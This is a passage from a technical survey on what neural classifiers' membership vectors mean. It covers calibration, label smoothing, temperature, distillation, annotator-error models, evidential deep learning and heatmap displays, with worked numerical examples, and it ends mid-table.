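Practitioners usually stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. Berta and colleagues split this loss into two parts. Calibration error measures how far the probabilities are from the observed frequencies. If there is none, 80% of the images that get 0.8 for "4" are 4s. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the probabilities, so it measures how well the vectors separate the classes. When Berta and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, the two errors were lowest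 at different times, and the usual stopping point was best for neither. They recommend stopping when refinement error is lowest and correcting the calibration afterwards. The choice of stopping rule can therefore change how spread out an image's vector is.

Even if a network is well calibrated, its uncertainty about an image doesn't show that the image is ambiguous. If a test set has equal numbers of all ten digits, a network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 for every image is perfectly calibrated. Its prediction for even the clearest 4 would have an entropy of 2.30 nats.

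### Label smoothing

With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $\alpha$, label smoothing replaces the one-hot label $y$ with

$$y'_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and a label-smoothing strength of 0.1, a common setting, the target is 0.91 for the labelled digit and 0.01 for each of the other nine. This target has an entropy of 0.50 nats. Every image labelled "4" gets it, even if the image is unmistakably a 4.

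If the network fits its smoothed targets perfectly, it learns $(1-\alpha)p_k + \alpha/K$ instead of the true probability $p_k$. The ambiguous digit's vector becomes 0.505, 0.388 and 0.037, with 0.01 for each of the other seven digits, and its entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.16 nats. Smoothing adds more entropy to the clear digit (0.50 nats) than to the ambiguous one (0.36 nats), but the ambiguous one still has the higher entropy. Anyone who knew the smoothing strength could recover the original probabilities by subtracting 0.01 from each entry and dividing by 0.9.

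Real networks fit some inputs better than others, and then smoothing can change which predictions look most certain. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, compare the slopes of the loss with and without smoothing. For each raw score, the difference is

$$\alpha\left(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

For the network's chosen category, $p_k$ is the true probability that the choice is right. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, smoothing adds a downward pull of 0.09 on the top score when $p_k = 1$, but only 0.01 when $p_k = 0.2$. So among predictions that would otherwise be equally confident, smoothing lowers the confidence of the correct ones more.

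Xia and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet that differed only in smoothing strength, and tested them on a mixture of photographs and sketches. They then looked at the most confident tenth of each network's predictions, 9,088 in all. Of these, 168 were wrong without smoothing, 470 with a strength of 0.1, and 905 with a strength of 0.3.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trace a related effect to the loss formula in *MaxSup*. Smoothing adds a penalty of $\alpha$ times the gap between the labelled category's score and the average score. Suppose an image of a 4 gets raw scores of 2 for "4", 3 for "9" and 0 for "7". The penalty is $\alpha(2 - 5/3)$, or $0.33\alpha$. If the score for "9" rises to 6, the penalty falls to $-0.67\alpha$, although the network is now more confident in the wrong answer. The rest of the loss pushes the score for "9" down more strongly than the penalty pushes it up,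 so smoothing weakens the correction of a mistake but does not reverse it. On ImageNet, accuracy was 74.21% without smoothing and 75.91% with it. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the part of the penalty that compares the label's score with lower scores, accuracy was 75.98%. It was 73.63% when they kept only the part that compares the label's score with higher scores.

The preceding experiments concern right and wrong answers. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) examines human disagreement directly, using the ChaosNLI items with 100 annotators each. Kohli trained language models on majority labels, on majority labels smoothed at five strengths, and on the annotators' full distributions. He correlated the entropy of each model's vectors with the entropy of the human answers on 467 new items. The correlation was 0.487 with majority labels,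 between 0.446 and 0.489 with smoothing, and 0.643 with the full distributions.

Smoothing did not help the models rank items by ambiguity, but it brought their vectors closer to the human distributions on average, reducing the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175 at the best strength. Heavier smoothing, at a strength of 0.5, matched the human distributions well on the third of the items with the most disagreement (0.143, against 0.167 for models trained on the full distributions) but poorly on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121). A good average match can therefore come from making every vector softer.

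Kohli's results also limit the argument about one-hot fitting. The models trained on majority labels still had a correlation of 0.487 with human disagreement. He trained them for only five passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest held-out loss, so they were less likely to become certain about every example.

### Temperature

Raising the temperature $T$ shrinks the gap between every pair of categories by the same factor:

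$$\log\frac{q_i}{q_j} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{T}$$

Raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 2. The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats, and the odds of the first category against the second fall from 7.4:1 to 2.7:1.

Changing the temperature can also change which of two images has the higher entropy. Suppose a second digit has raw scores of 20, 20 and 0. Its probabilities are 0.50, 0.50 and almost zero at both temperatures, so its entropy stays at 0.69 nats. That is higher than the first digit's entropy at temperature 1 but lower than it at temperature 2. A claim that one input is more ambiguous than another may therefore depend on a constant that someone chose for other reasons.

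The usual reason for adjusting the vector is to improve calibration. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The gap was 0.150 with one-hot labels. Setting the temperature to 1.9 after training reduced it to 0.021, while training with a smoothing strength of 0.05 reduced it to 0.024 at temperature 1. Both methods apply the same adjustment to clear and ambiguous images. In Kohli's experiment, choosing the best temperature for the models trained on majority labels raised the correlation with human disagreement only from 0.487 to 0.491.

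### Class frequencies

A classifier's probabilities also depend on how common each class was in training. By Bayes' rule, for an image $x$,

$$\log\frac{P(9\mid x)}{P(4\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid 9)}{P(x\mid 4)} + \log\frac{P(9)}{P(4)}$$

The first term on the right depends on the image and the second only on the class frequencies. Doubling the number of 9s adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds of "9" for every image. If a network matches the true probabilities, a vector of 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03 becomes 0.39, 0.59 and 0.02, so the answer for the same image changes from "4" to "9".

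This shift is correct if 9s are twice as common wherever the classifier will be used, because a doubtful digit is then more likely to be a 9, but it is a training artefact if someone doubled the 9s to balance a dataset or to train the network more on them. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* describes a correction for networks that specialise in a few classes and are trained on too many examples of them. The correction adds the log of the oversampling ratio to the raw score of the category that combines all other classes.

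Hinton, Vinyals and Dean also trained a small network on a larger network's soft vectors for handwritten digits, but left out every image of a 3. The small network misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Adding 3.5 to its raw score for "3" on every image, which multiplies the odds of "3" by about 33, reduced this to 14. So the network could recognise the shape of a 3 quite well, and its low probabilities for "3" came mostly from the absence of 3s in training.

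### Soft targets from other models

Training one network on another's vectors is called distillation. The network that supplies the vectors is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, show that at temperature 1 the student in effect learns from the target

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \alpha\,p^{\text{teacher}}_k$$

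The student's target follows the label smoothing formula, with the teacher's vector in place of the uniform one. For example, if the label is "4", the teacher's vector is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) with "4" first, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, then the student's target is (0.83, 0.12, 0.05). Any spread in the teacher's vector that comes from its own temperature, smoothing or class frequencies passes into the student's targets.

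A student can learn a teacher's response to unfamiliar images without training on any. In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) gave a teacher extra training to produce even vectors for unfamiliar images, then trained students on its vectors for familiar images only. At separating unfamiliar photographs of scenes from familiar images, the students scored 99.94 and the teacher 99.99, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. A student's spread-out vector for an odd image may therefore result from extra training that only its teacher received. Label smoothing, by contrast, made networks worse at detecting unfamiliar images at every strength that Lee and Cheon tried.

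Other methods produce soft targets without a separate teacher. *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) averages a network's vectors over all the images of a category that it classifies correctly, and uses the average as part of the target for that category in the next pass through the data. The target for "cat" gives more weight to other animals than to vehicles, which seems sensible. But it gives "dog" the same weight for a sharp photograph of a cat as for a blurred one, so it reflects how the categories resemble each other, not whether a given photograph is ambiguous.

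Guo, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Label Confusion Learning to Enhance Text Classification Models*, do vary the target from one text to the next. They compute a vector $c$ of similarities between the text and each label, with entries that add up to 1, and use the target

$$\text{softmax}(\alpha y + c)$$

In their main experiments, $\alpha$ is 4. For one of their news collections, which has 20 categories, the formula then gives the labelled category between 0.72 and 0.89 and no other category more than 0.04, whatever the similarities are. An article that divided readers 55 to 42 could not receive a target close to that split. So $\alpha$ largely determines how spread out the targets are, and the text changes them only slightly.

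### Do soft targets contain real similarities?

The usual explanation for why distillation works is that the teacher's small probabilities contain information about how classes resemble each other. In Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's example, a network is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

Yuan and colleagues challenged this explanation by using very poor teachers. They trained one network for a single pass through CIFAR-100, after which it classified 15.48% of test images correctly. A student that scored 68.38% on its own reached 70.65% with this teacher and 71.05% with a fully trained version of it. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require an accurate teacher. They concluded that softening the targets matters at least as much as the similarities in them. But random guessing would be right 1% of the time on CIFAR-100, so the poor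 teacher may still have learned some broad resemblances between classes.

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) replaced the teacher with a uniform vector. Across 22 experimental set-ups with images, sound and text, this often produced the largest improvements. An improvement in the student is therefore poor evidence that the teacher's vectors were meaningful. When students did come to resemble a real teacher, their agreement with it tended to increase more on its mistakes than on its correct answers.

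However, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* that most earlier studies trained the teacher and student on the same data. They instead gave the student only part of the teacher's data and compared distillation with label smoothing. The table shows their results for CIFAR-100.

| Student's share of the teacher's data | Accuracy with one-hot labels | Gain from label smoothing (points) | Gain from the teacher's vectors (points) |
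|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.44% | 0.48 | 9.77 |
| 10% | 35.36% | 0.38 | 25.46 |
| 100% | 74.42% | 0.47 | 2.12 |

Softer targets alone can't explain a gain of 25 points, so the teacher's vectors must have contained information that it learned from the other 90% of the images. With all the data, both gains are small, and softer targets alone might explain much of the benefit.

The missing 3s support the same conclusion, since the student could not have learned what a 3 looks like from a uniform vector. An experiment by Müller and colleagues with two teachers trained on handwritten digits also supports it. The teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate than the other teacher (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher error rate than the other student (0.91% against 0.74%). Müller and colleagues' explanation is that smoothing removed differences between images of the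 same class, although researchers dispute how to interpret their supporting plots.

Real similarities in a teacher's vectors do not necessarily match the mistakes other networks make. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) compares a teacher's average vector for each class with the errors of a separate baseline network. With the correct class excluded, the average overlap was about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

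An image can resemble another class without being ambiguous. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean describe a 2 that gets a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and say that these may be reversed for another 2. We can tell from these probabilities which other digit each 2 looks more like, but both are clearly 2s. In one of their experiments, the student learned from vectors computed at temperature 20, which turns odds of a million to one in favour of "2" over "3" into two to one.

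## When does the training objective leave the vector undetermined?

The training objective leaves a membership vector undetermined when several vectors fit the training data equally well. This problem is separate from the effects of temperature, smoothing and class frequencies, which each change the vector's value. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions fix it to a single value. If a vector is not identifiable, more data of the same kind won't determine it, and the value a program returns depends on something else, such as its random starting point or a constant that someone chose.

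This happens in models that infer hidden true labels from annotators' votes, and in networks that output a whole distribution over membership vectors.

### One split vote, many explanations

Suppose that 70% of annotators call a digit a 4 and 30% call it a 9. The digit may be a clear 4 that annotators misread 30% of the time. Or the digit may be readable as either number, and the annotators make no mistakes.

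A confusion matrix makes the comparison exact. Its left column gives the shares of annotators who answer "4" (top) and "9" (bottom) when the digit is a 4, and its right column does the same for a 9. Multiplying the matrix by a membership vector gives the expected vote:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7\\0.3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.7\\0.3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9\\0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

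The first product describes unreliable annotators and a clear digit, the second perfect annotators and an ambiguous digit, and the third somewhat unreliable annotators and a somewhat ambiguous digit. In general, if $A$ is the confusion matrix and $m$ the membership vector, then $Am = (AR)(R^{-1}m)$ for any invertible matrix $R$. Every $R$ that leaves valid probabilities in both factors gives another explanation. A thousand more votes on this digit would give a more precise estimate of the 0.7, but they wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

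### Assuming a single true label

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem in patient records, where several people record the same fact and nobody knows the true answer. The model gives each item one hidden true class and each annotator a confusion matrix. The fitting procedure alternates between computing each item's class probabilities from the current error rates and class frequencies, and re-estimating those rates and frequencies from the probabilities.

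The model also assumes that annotators make their errors independently. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, this means an annotator's response depends on the item only through its true label. The model therefore gives a neatly printed 4 and a 4 with an almost closed top the same chance of being read as a 9.

Under these assumptions, several annotators per item can restore a unique answer. Take the simplest case, with two equally common labels and one accuracy $a_i$ for each annotator $i$, whichever label is true. If annotators $i$ and $j$ agree on a share $P_{ij}$ of the items, then

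$$2P_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

With two annotators, the rate at which they agree gives one equation for two unknown accuracies, while three annotators give three equations for three unknowns. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the items, the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 fit equally well with the two label names swapped, so we also have to assume that annotators do better than chance. With more than two labels, the proofs described in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) use the joint answers of three annotators at a time.

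However, the answer is unique only because the model assumes that no item is ambiguous. If every digit were slightly ambiguous, a perfect reader might give the more common reading 90% of the time and the other reading 10%. Annotators with accuracies of 1.0, 0.875 and 0.75 would then produce the same votes as before, with the same agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62%. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the most accurate annotator misreads a tenth of the digits or reads ambiguous digits perfectly.

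Assuming a single true label also changes what the membership vector means. Suppose that both labels are equally common and annotators are 70% accurate. A vote of 2 to 1 for "4" gives "4" a probability of 0.70, and a vote of 7 to 3 gives it 0.97. At 35 to 15, the odds are about 23 million to one. In both of the larger votes, 30% of annotators dissent, but the vector becomes practically one-hot as votes accumulate. In this model, a spread-out vector reflects too few votes rather than an ambiguous digit.

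### Clear examples and shared error rates

Adding items whose labels are known is the most direct way to separate the two accounts. If the best annotator gets every clearly printed digit right, the earlier mistakes probably came from the digits. ChaosNLI's annotators answered about 92% of their hidden checks correctly. With that accuracy for both labels, a 70/30 vote corresponds to a membership vector of about 0.74 and 0.26, since

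$$0.92\times0.74+0.08\times0.26\approx0.70$$

This correction assumes that annotators slip as often on hard items as on easy ones, which nobody can check on the hard items themselves.

The number of unknowns is another difficulty. With $M$ annotators and $K$ categories, the number of error rates grows as $M \cdot K^2$, and *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) concludes that estimating them takes at least on the order of that many annotations. In CIFAR-10H, for example, each person sorted 200 images, 20 from each of the ten categories. One person's full confusion matrix has 90 free entries, and a confusion that happens 5% of the time would appear once on average in a category's 20 images. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) reports that Dawid and Skene's model overfits, and proposes a single confusion matrix for everyone or a hybrid of shared and individual ones.

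Sharing error rates makes the estimates more stable, but people may not make the same errors. In their study of satellite images, Hechinger and colleagues use one matrix for all eleven experts, although they found that the experts' voting habits differed. They state that the model allows ambiguity only in the experts' opinions about an image's class, not in the class itself. They justify this by noting that the images came from areas outlined to be largely uniform. The computed classes still have no names, so a further step must match them to the 17 landscape types.

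Letting some items be harder than others would improve the model, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation* says it is unclear whether models with both item difficulty and annotator ability are identifiable. For example, if the chance of a correct answer depends on the product of an annotator's skill and an item's easiness, doubling every skill and halving every easiness leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so a further assumption has to set the scale.

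### Dropping the true label

Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop*, take the opposite approach and give up the single true label. They give each item a vector of real numbers $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$, one per category, which they call a label embedding. The exponentials of these numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The model draws a membership vector $\pi$ from this distribution and then draws the annotators' votes from $\pi$. The expected share of category $k$ is

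$$E(\pi_k)=\frac{\exp(Z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(Z_j)}$$

which is the softmax formula again. The sum in the denominator determines how closely $\pi$ clusters around these expected shares.

In the model, the embeddings of all items also follow a common bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, whose centre and correlations are estimated from the whole dataset. An item's embedding therefore depends partly on other items. For example, nine of the eleven experts labelled one satellite image as bush or scrub, and two chose scattered trees. Its embedding has small positive values for all the non-urban types, including those nobody chose. In one item from the inference data, the context describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom, and the statement is that she is sewing. Of 100 annotators, 35 answered "definitely correct", 34 "definitely incorrect" and 31 "neither". For ambiguous items like this,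 the model tends to favour "neither", even when another answer has more votes.

This borrowing is sensible when votes are few, and the estimate is impossible without it. For a single item, the likelihood is always highest when the Dirichlet distribution has shrunk to a single point at the observed shares. For example, a vote of 7 to 3 has a probability of about 0.27 if the true share is exactly 0.7, but only 0.19 if the share is drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 7 and 3. Only the common distribution over the embeddings prevents this shrinkage, so the spread around an item's expected shares comes from that assumption and not from the item's own votes.

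An embedding near the centre, where the model is least certain, can mean either that annotators disagreed or that few were asked. In one experiment, Hechinger and her co-authors kept all 100 annotations for 514 inference items, sampled 25 annotations per item for another 500, and sampled 5 per item for a further 500. The embeddings based on 5 annotations lay closer to the centre than those based on 25 or 100, which looked almost the same as each other.

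The label-embedding model has no confusion matrices, so it attributes careless votes to the item. Suppose seven experts assign a satellite image to one type and four assign it to another. The earlier model infers that the image belongs to one type and that some experts were mistaken, while the label-embedding model infers that the image is mixed. Researchers can't choose between these descriptions from the votes alone, but they can by looking at the image or asking the experts.

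### Distributions over membership vectors

Evidential deep learning is meant to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with one network. The network outputs the parameters $m_1,\dots,m_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution over membership vectors, rather than a single vector. The mean of this distribution is the ordinary prediction, and its spread is supposed to reflect epistemic uncertainty. Users often measure epistemic uncertainty with the vacuity, which *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty, gives as $K/\sum_j m_j$.

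Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues examine whether training can determine that spread in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). The difficulty begins with the formula for the predicted label:

$$P(y=k)=\frac{m_k}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Parameters of (2, 2) and (200, 200) for "4" and "9" both give each label a probability of one half. Yet the first distribution covers almost every possible membership vector, while the second is concentrated on shares very close to 50/50. Similarly, (5.5, 4.2, 0.3) and (550, 420, 30) both predict label probabilities of 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03.

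Methods of this kind train the network with one of two losses. Write $\theta$ for a membership vector drawn from the network's Dirichlet distribution and $L$ for an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. The "inner" loss averages the vectors first and then scores the average. The "outer" loss scores each vector and then averages the scores:

$$\text{inner: } L\big(y,\,E[\theta]\big)\qquad\qquad \text{outer: } E\big[L(y,\theta)\big]$$

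The table shows both losses, in nats, for a digit whose label is equally likely to be "4" or "9".

| Distribution over the probability of "4" | Middle 95% of the distribution | Vacuity | Inner loss | Outer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet (2, 2) | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.833 |
| Dirichlet (200, 200) | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.693 | 0.694 |
| A single point at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

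The inner loss is the same in every row. This is the classification case of Theorem 3.2 of Jürgens and colleagues, in which the best parameters are not unique because different values of $m$ give the same predictions. If the network computes each $m_k$ as the exponential of a raw score, adding 4.6 to both scores turns (2, 2) into (200, 200) and leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged.

Even when the training objective determines a unique answer, that answer may be wrong. For models that predict counts, such as the number of events in an hour, the corresponding parameters are identifiable. But training picks the values that best describe the scatter of the counts, and nothing makes those values reflect how much the network has left to learn.

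The outer loss does distinguish between the rows, but it is lowest when there is no spread. Theorem 3.3 proves that a Dirac delta, a distribution concentrated on a single vector, is among the minimisers for any loss that is convex in the prediction (as cross-entropy is) and any network flexible enough to represent the solution. Moving away from the best vector in either direction raises the loss more than moving towards it can lower it, so spreading out only adds to the average loss. The network would therefore show no epistemic uncertainty even after training on a small dataset.

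### The reference distribution

To say that the spread is wrong, one needs an account of what it should be. Jürgens and colleagues propose one based on retraining. Imagine drawing a fresh training set of $N$ examples, training an ordinary classifier on it, and recording its membership vector for the input $x$. The reference distribution is the distribution of that vector over all possible training sets $D_N$:

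$$q_N(\theta\mid x)=P\big(\hat\theta_{D_N}(x)=\theta\big)$$

The spread should reflect how much the vector would vary across 100 retrained classifiers. Jürgens and colleagues don't claim that this variation is the only correct measure of epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the choice of network, loss and optimiser.

Most evidential methods add a penalty, or regulariser, that keeps the Dirichlet distributions from becoming too narrow. A common form penalises the distance from a uniform distribution $u$ over all membership vectors, summed over the training examples:

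$$\text{total loss}=\sum_i L_i+\lambda\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(m(x_i))\,\|\,u\big)$$

Minimising this total is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss while holding the summed penalty to a fixed level. Jürgens and colleagues therefore describe the regulariser as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data. The budget depends on $\lambda$, which the designer picks, while the spread of the reference distribution depends on the data. Theorem 3.4 states that for any source of data there are some $\lambda$ and some input for which the two differ. This result is fairly weak because it leaves open whether a well-chosen $\lambda$ could make them match for every input.

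Their simulation addresses that gap. They generated inputs $x$ between 0 and 0.5 and gave each a yes-or-no label, with the probability of "yes" set to

$$\theta(x)=0.5+0.4\sin(2\pi x)$$

Since they knew the true probability, they could draw as many training sets as they liked. They estimated the reference distribution by training ordinary networks on 100 training sets, and did this for sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. They then compared the reference distribution with the output of evidential networks of the same design.

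Without a regulariser, the outer loss gave very narrow distributions, as the theorem predicts. With $\lambda=0.01$ they were wider but still far from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there was no training data. The overall mismatch changed little across six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5.

Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random initial weights. With the inner loss, the parameters varied widely between runs. With the outer loss, they were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding the regulariser greatly reduced the variation between runs with the inner loss and slowed the growth with the outer loss. So results may be stable across seeds only because every run used the same regularisation strength $\lambda$.

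### What the regulariser puts in its place

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out exactly what many of these methods learn. If the true label probabilities for an image are $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the penalty is the one above and the ordinary loss is the outer cross-entropy, then the ideal network outputs a Dirichlet distribution with the parameters

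$$m_k=1+\frac{p_k}{\lambda}$$

The number of training examples doesn't appear in this formula. For the digit with true shares of 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03 among ten categories, $\lambda=0.01$ gives parameters of 56, 43 and 4, and 1 for each of the other seven categories. They add up to 110, so the vacuity is 10/110, or 0.09. With $\lambda=0.1$, they add up to 20 and the vacuity is 0.5. An unmistakable 4 has the same totals and the same vacuity, because its label probabilities also add up to 1.

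The average vector also changes, to 0.51, 0.39 and 0.04 at the lower setting and about 0.33, 0.26 and 0.07 at the higher one, with the rest shared among the other seven digits. Label smoothing would give the same values at strengths of 0.09 and 0.5. The regulariser therefore distorts both the part of the output meant to show ambiguity and the part meant to show ignorance.

Shen and colleagues confirmed both effects in trained networks. As they increased the amount of training data, test accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with $\lambda$, even though the images were the same. They also found an error in the earlier proofs by Bengs and others that had raised the problem of uncertainty that never vanishes. Those proofs treated the entropy of a single point as zero, when it is minus infinity. The conclusion still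 holds because the new theorem implies it.

In practice, people set this constant separately for each dataset. The experiments in *probly* use 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, with a loss based on squared error. That loss has no simple formula for the ideal parameters, but Shen and colleagues' theorem still gives a fixed target that does not depend on sample size.

### Why the methods can still detect unfamiliar images

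Evidential methods often do well at detecting images unlike those in the training set. Jürgens and colleagues point out that this task needs only a ranking. A detector works if unfamiliar images usually get a higher score than familiar ones, whatever the scores mean.

Shen and colleagues attribute the ranking to training, which pushes the sum of the Dirichlet parameters up to a large value on familiar images. Some methods also train on unfamiliar images and push their sums down. Detectors based on a quantity called energy do almost the same thing with the sum of the exponentials of a classifier's raw scores, but they are not presented as separating two kinds of uncertainty.

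If evidential networks are detectors of this kind, a smaller $\lambda$ should improve detection, because it raises the sum for familiar images. Shen and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 with four sets of unfamiliar images, and smaller values gave better detection. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the spread measures a lack of knowledge, because such a measurement would have a correct size. Good detection therefore supports the claim that an image with a low sum is unusual, but not that it lies between a 4 and a 9.

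### Repairs and their limits

Shen and colleagues propose a fix that makes the definition depend on the training data again. They train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This approximates the reference distribution, and the reported epistemic uncertainty now falls as data are added. The method requires training all the extra networks.

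Even retraining misses part of the uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in a position paper that existing methods leave out bias, the error that all the retrained networks share. They trained an ensemble on synthetic data that had almost no noise in a region where the true curve was hard to learn. The networks all smoothed over the curve in the same way, so they disagreed little, and the method attributed their shared error to noise in the data. Too few pointed 4s in the training data would similarly mislead an ensemble of digit classifiers.

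*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) changes both the distribution and the loss. It replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a mixture of Dirichlets, which can distinguish "probably a clear 4 or a clear 9" from "an even blend". It also drops the KL penalty, and reports that epistemic uncertainty falls with more data. But its loss averages the squared error over the distribution, which equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so it penalizes spread. The added squared error on the mixture weights doesn't reward spread, so the ideal solution is again a single point. The falling uncertainty might only show that training has moved closer to that point.

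Another problem with their benchmark is that it counts a method as better if it assigns higher epistemic uncertainty to Ambiguous-MNIST digits than to ordinary ones, although both kinds are in the training data. A small difference would be reasonable, because estimating a share near one half takes more labels than estimating a share near one. But a large difference would mean that the epistemic score was responding to ambiguity, which is supposed to be aleatoric.

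Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, accept that the spread does not vanish with unlimited data and rename it "distributional uncertainty". They interpret the parameters as imaginary label counts that the network assigns to each image. In their experiments, vacuity closely followed two standard measures of a Dirichlet distribution's spread, mostly because all three are calculated from the same parameters and shrink as the parameters' sum grows. Disagreement within an ensemble behaved differently, which supports the critics' view that vacuity does not measure what would change if the model were retrained. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies the method to clicks on search results but treats it as a heuristic, using a regulariser and early stopping to keep the distributions from collapsing.

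A test of the spread itself would be more useful than another loss, but a model passes the test that Hoarau (2026) proposes in *Can we trust our models?* whenever its mean is right. The test groups the inputs that get the same distribution and checks whether the distribution's variance equals the average squared distance between its vectors and the observed label frequency. That distance is always the variance plus the squared error of the mean, so the two are equal whenever that error is zero. If half the digits in a group are 4s, then (2, 2) and (200, 200) both pass. Hoarau also proves that in a model that passes, the spread carries no information about the label beyond what the mean gives.

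Collecting several labels per image would distinguish these two outputs. If the digits in the group varied as (2, 2) describes, two annotators of the same digit would agree 60% of the time, compared with 50% under (200, 200). The agreement rate would show how much ambiguity varies among digits that the network treats alike, but not how much the network would change with more training data.

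## What can a picture of the membership matrix show?

A test set of 1,000 digits gives 1,000 membership vectors, too many to read one at a time. Researchers therefore stack them as the rows of a membership matrix and usually draw the matrix as a heatmap, a grid in which the colour of each cell shows the size of one number.

### Making a heatmap

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Triple-Matrix-Recovery-Based Auto-Weighted Label Propagation for Classification*, published heatmaps of this kind for photographs of faces. Label propagation passes labels from labelled images to similar unlabelled ones. The database shows 68 people, and they used 20 labelled and 22 unlabelled photographs of each. Their heatmaps have a row for each person and a column for each of the 1,496 unlabelled photographs, so each column is one photograph's vector. Brighter cells stand for larger values. If the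 columns are grouped by person and the method recognises every photograph, the bright cells form a staircase from one corner to the other.

Zhang and colleagues drew such heatmaps for six methods and judged that their own gave clearer clusters with fewer stray values. But this is little evidence about the faces themselves, because the method is designed to favor vectors with only one nonzero entry. It splits the estimated matrix into a "clean" part and an error part, and classifies from the clean part. If a photograph looked like two people, the method would tend to treat the second person's share as an error. They also drew the error part, which is a better place to start looking for ambiguous faces.

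How a heatmap looks depends on several choices, including the order of the rows. In random order, even a very accurate classifier's matrix looks like random noise. Sorting the rows by true label makes the blocks visible. Sorting them by the category with the largest entry is riskier, because it produces a bright diagonal even when the vectors are pure noise. For example, if every possible vector over ten categories is equally likely, the diagonal cells average 0.29 after sorting and the others 0.08, although the vectors contain no information about the inputs.

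The colour scale determines which differences a viewer can see. On a linear scale from 0 to 1, a probability of 0.03 looks almost the same as zero. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 0.0001 to 0.01 looks as large as the step from 0.01 to 1, so a clear 4 can appear to have substantial membership in the "9" category.

Normalisation can be even more misleading. Some heatmaps divide each row by its largest entry to make faint rows visible. The vector 0.55, 0.42, 0.03 then becomes 1, 0.76, 0.05. A vector that gives 0.1 to each of the ten digits becomes a row of ones, the brightest in the picture, although it favours no digit. Dividing each column by its largest entry has a similar effect on categories. If the largest entry in the column for "7" is 0.03, that entry appears at full brightness.

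The choice of inputs matters too. A heatmap of only the most uncertain images makes a network look uncertain in general, and a heatmap of training images can make it look too certain. For example, Müller and colleagues found that in a network trained with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, one category's training images formed a very tight cluster, while its validation images spread towards the other categories.

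### Opposite data behind the same average

Many heatmaps show one row per category rather than one per input, with each row the average of the vectors for that category. Suppose the row for true 4s has 0.6 under "4" and 0.4 under "9". This average can arise in very different ways:

| Vectors of the individual 4s | Average | Mean entropy (nats) | Histogram of the number for "4" |
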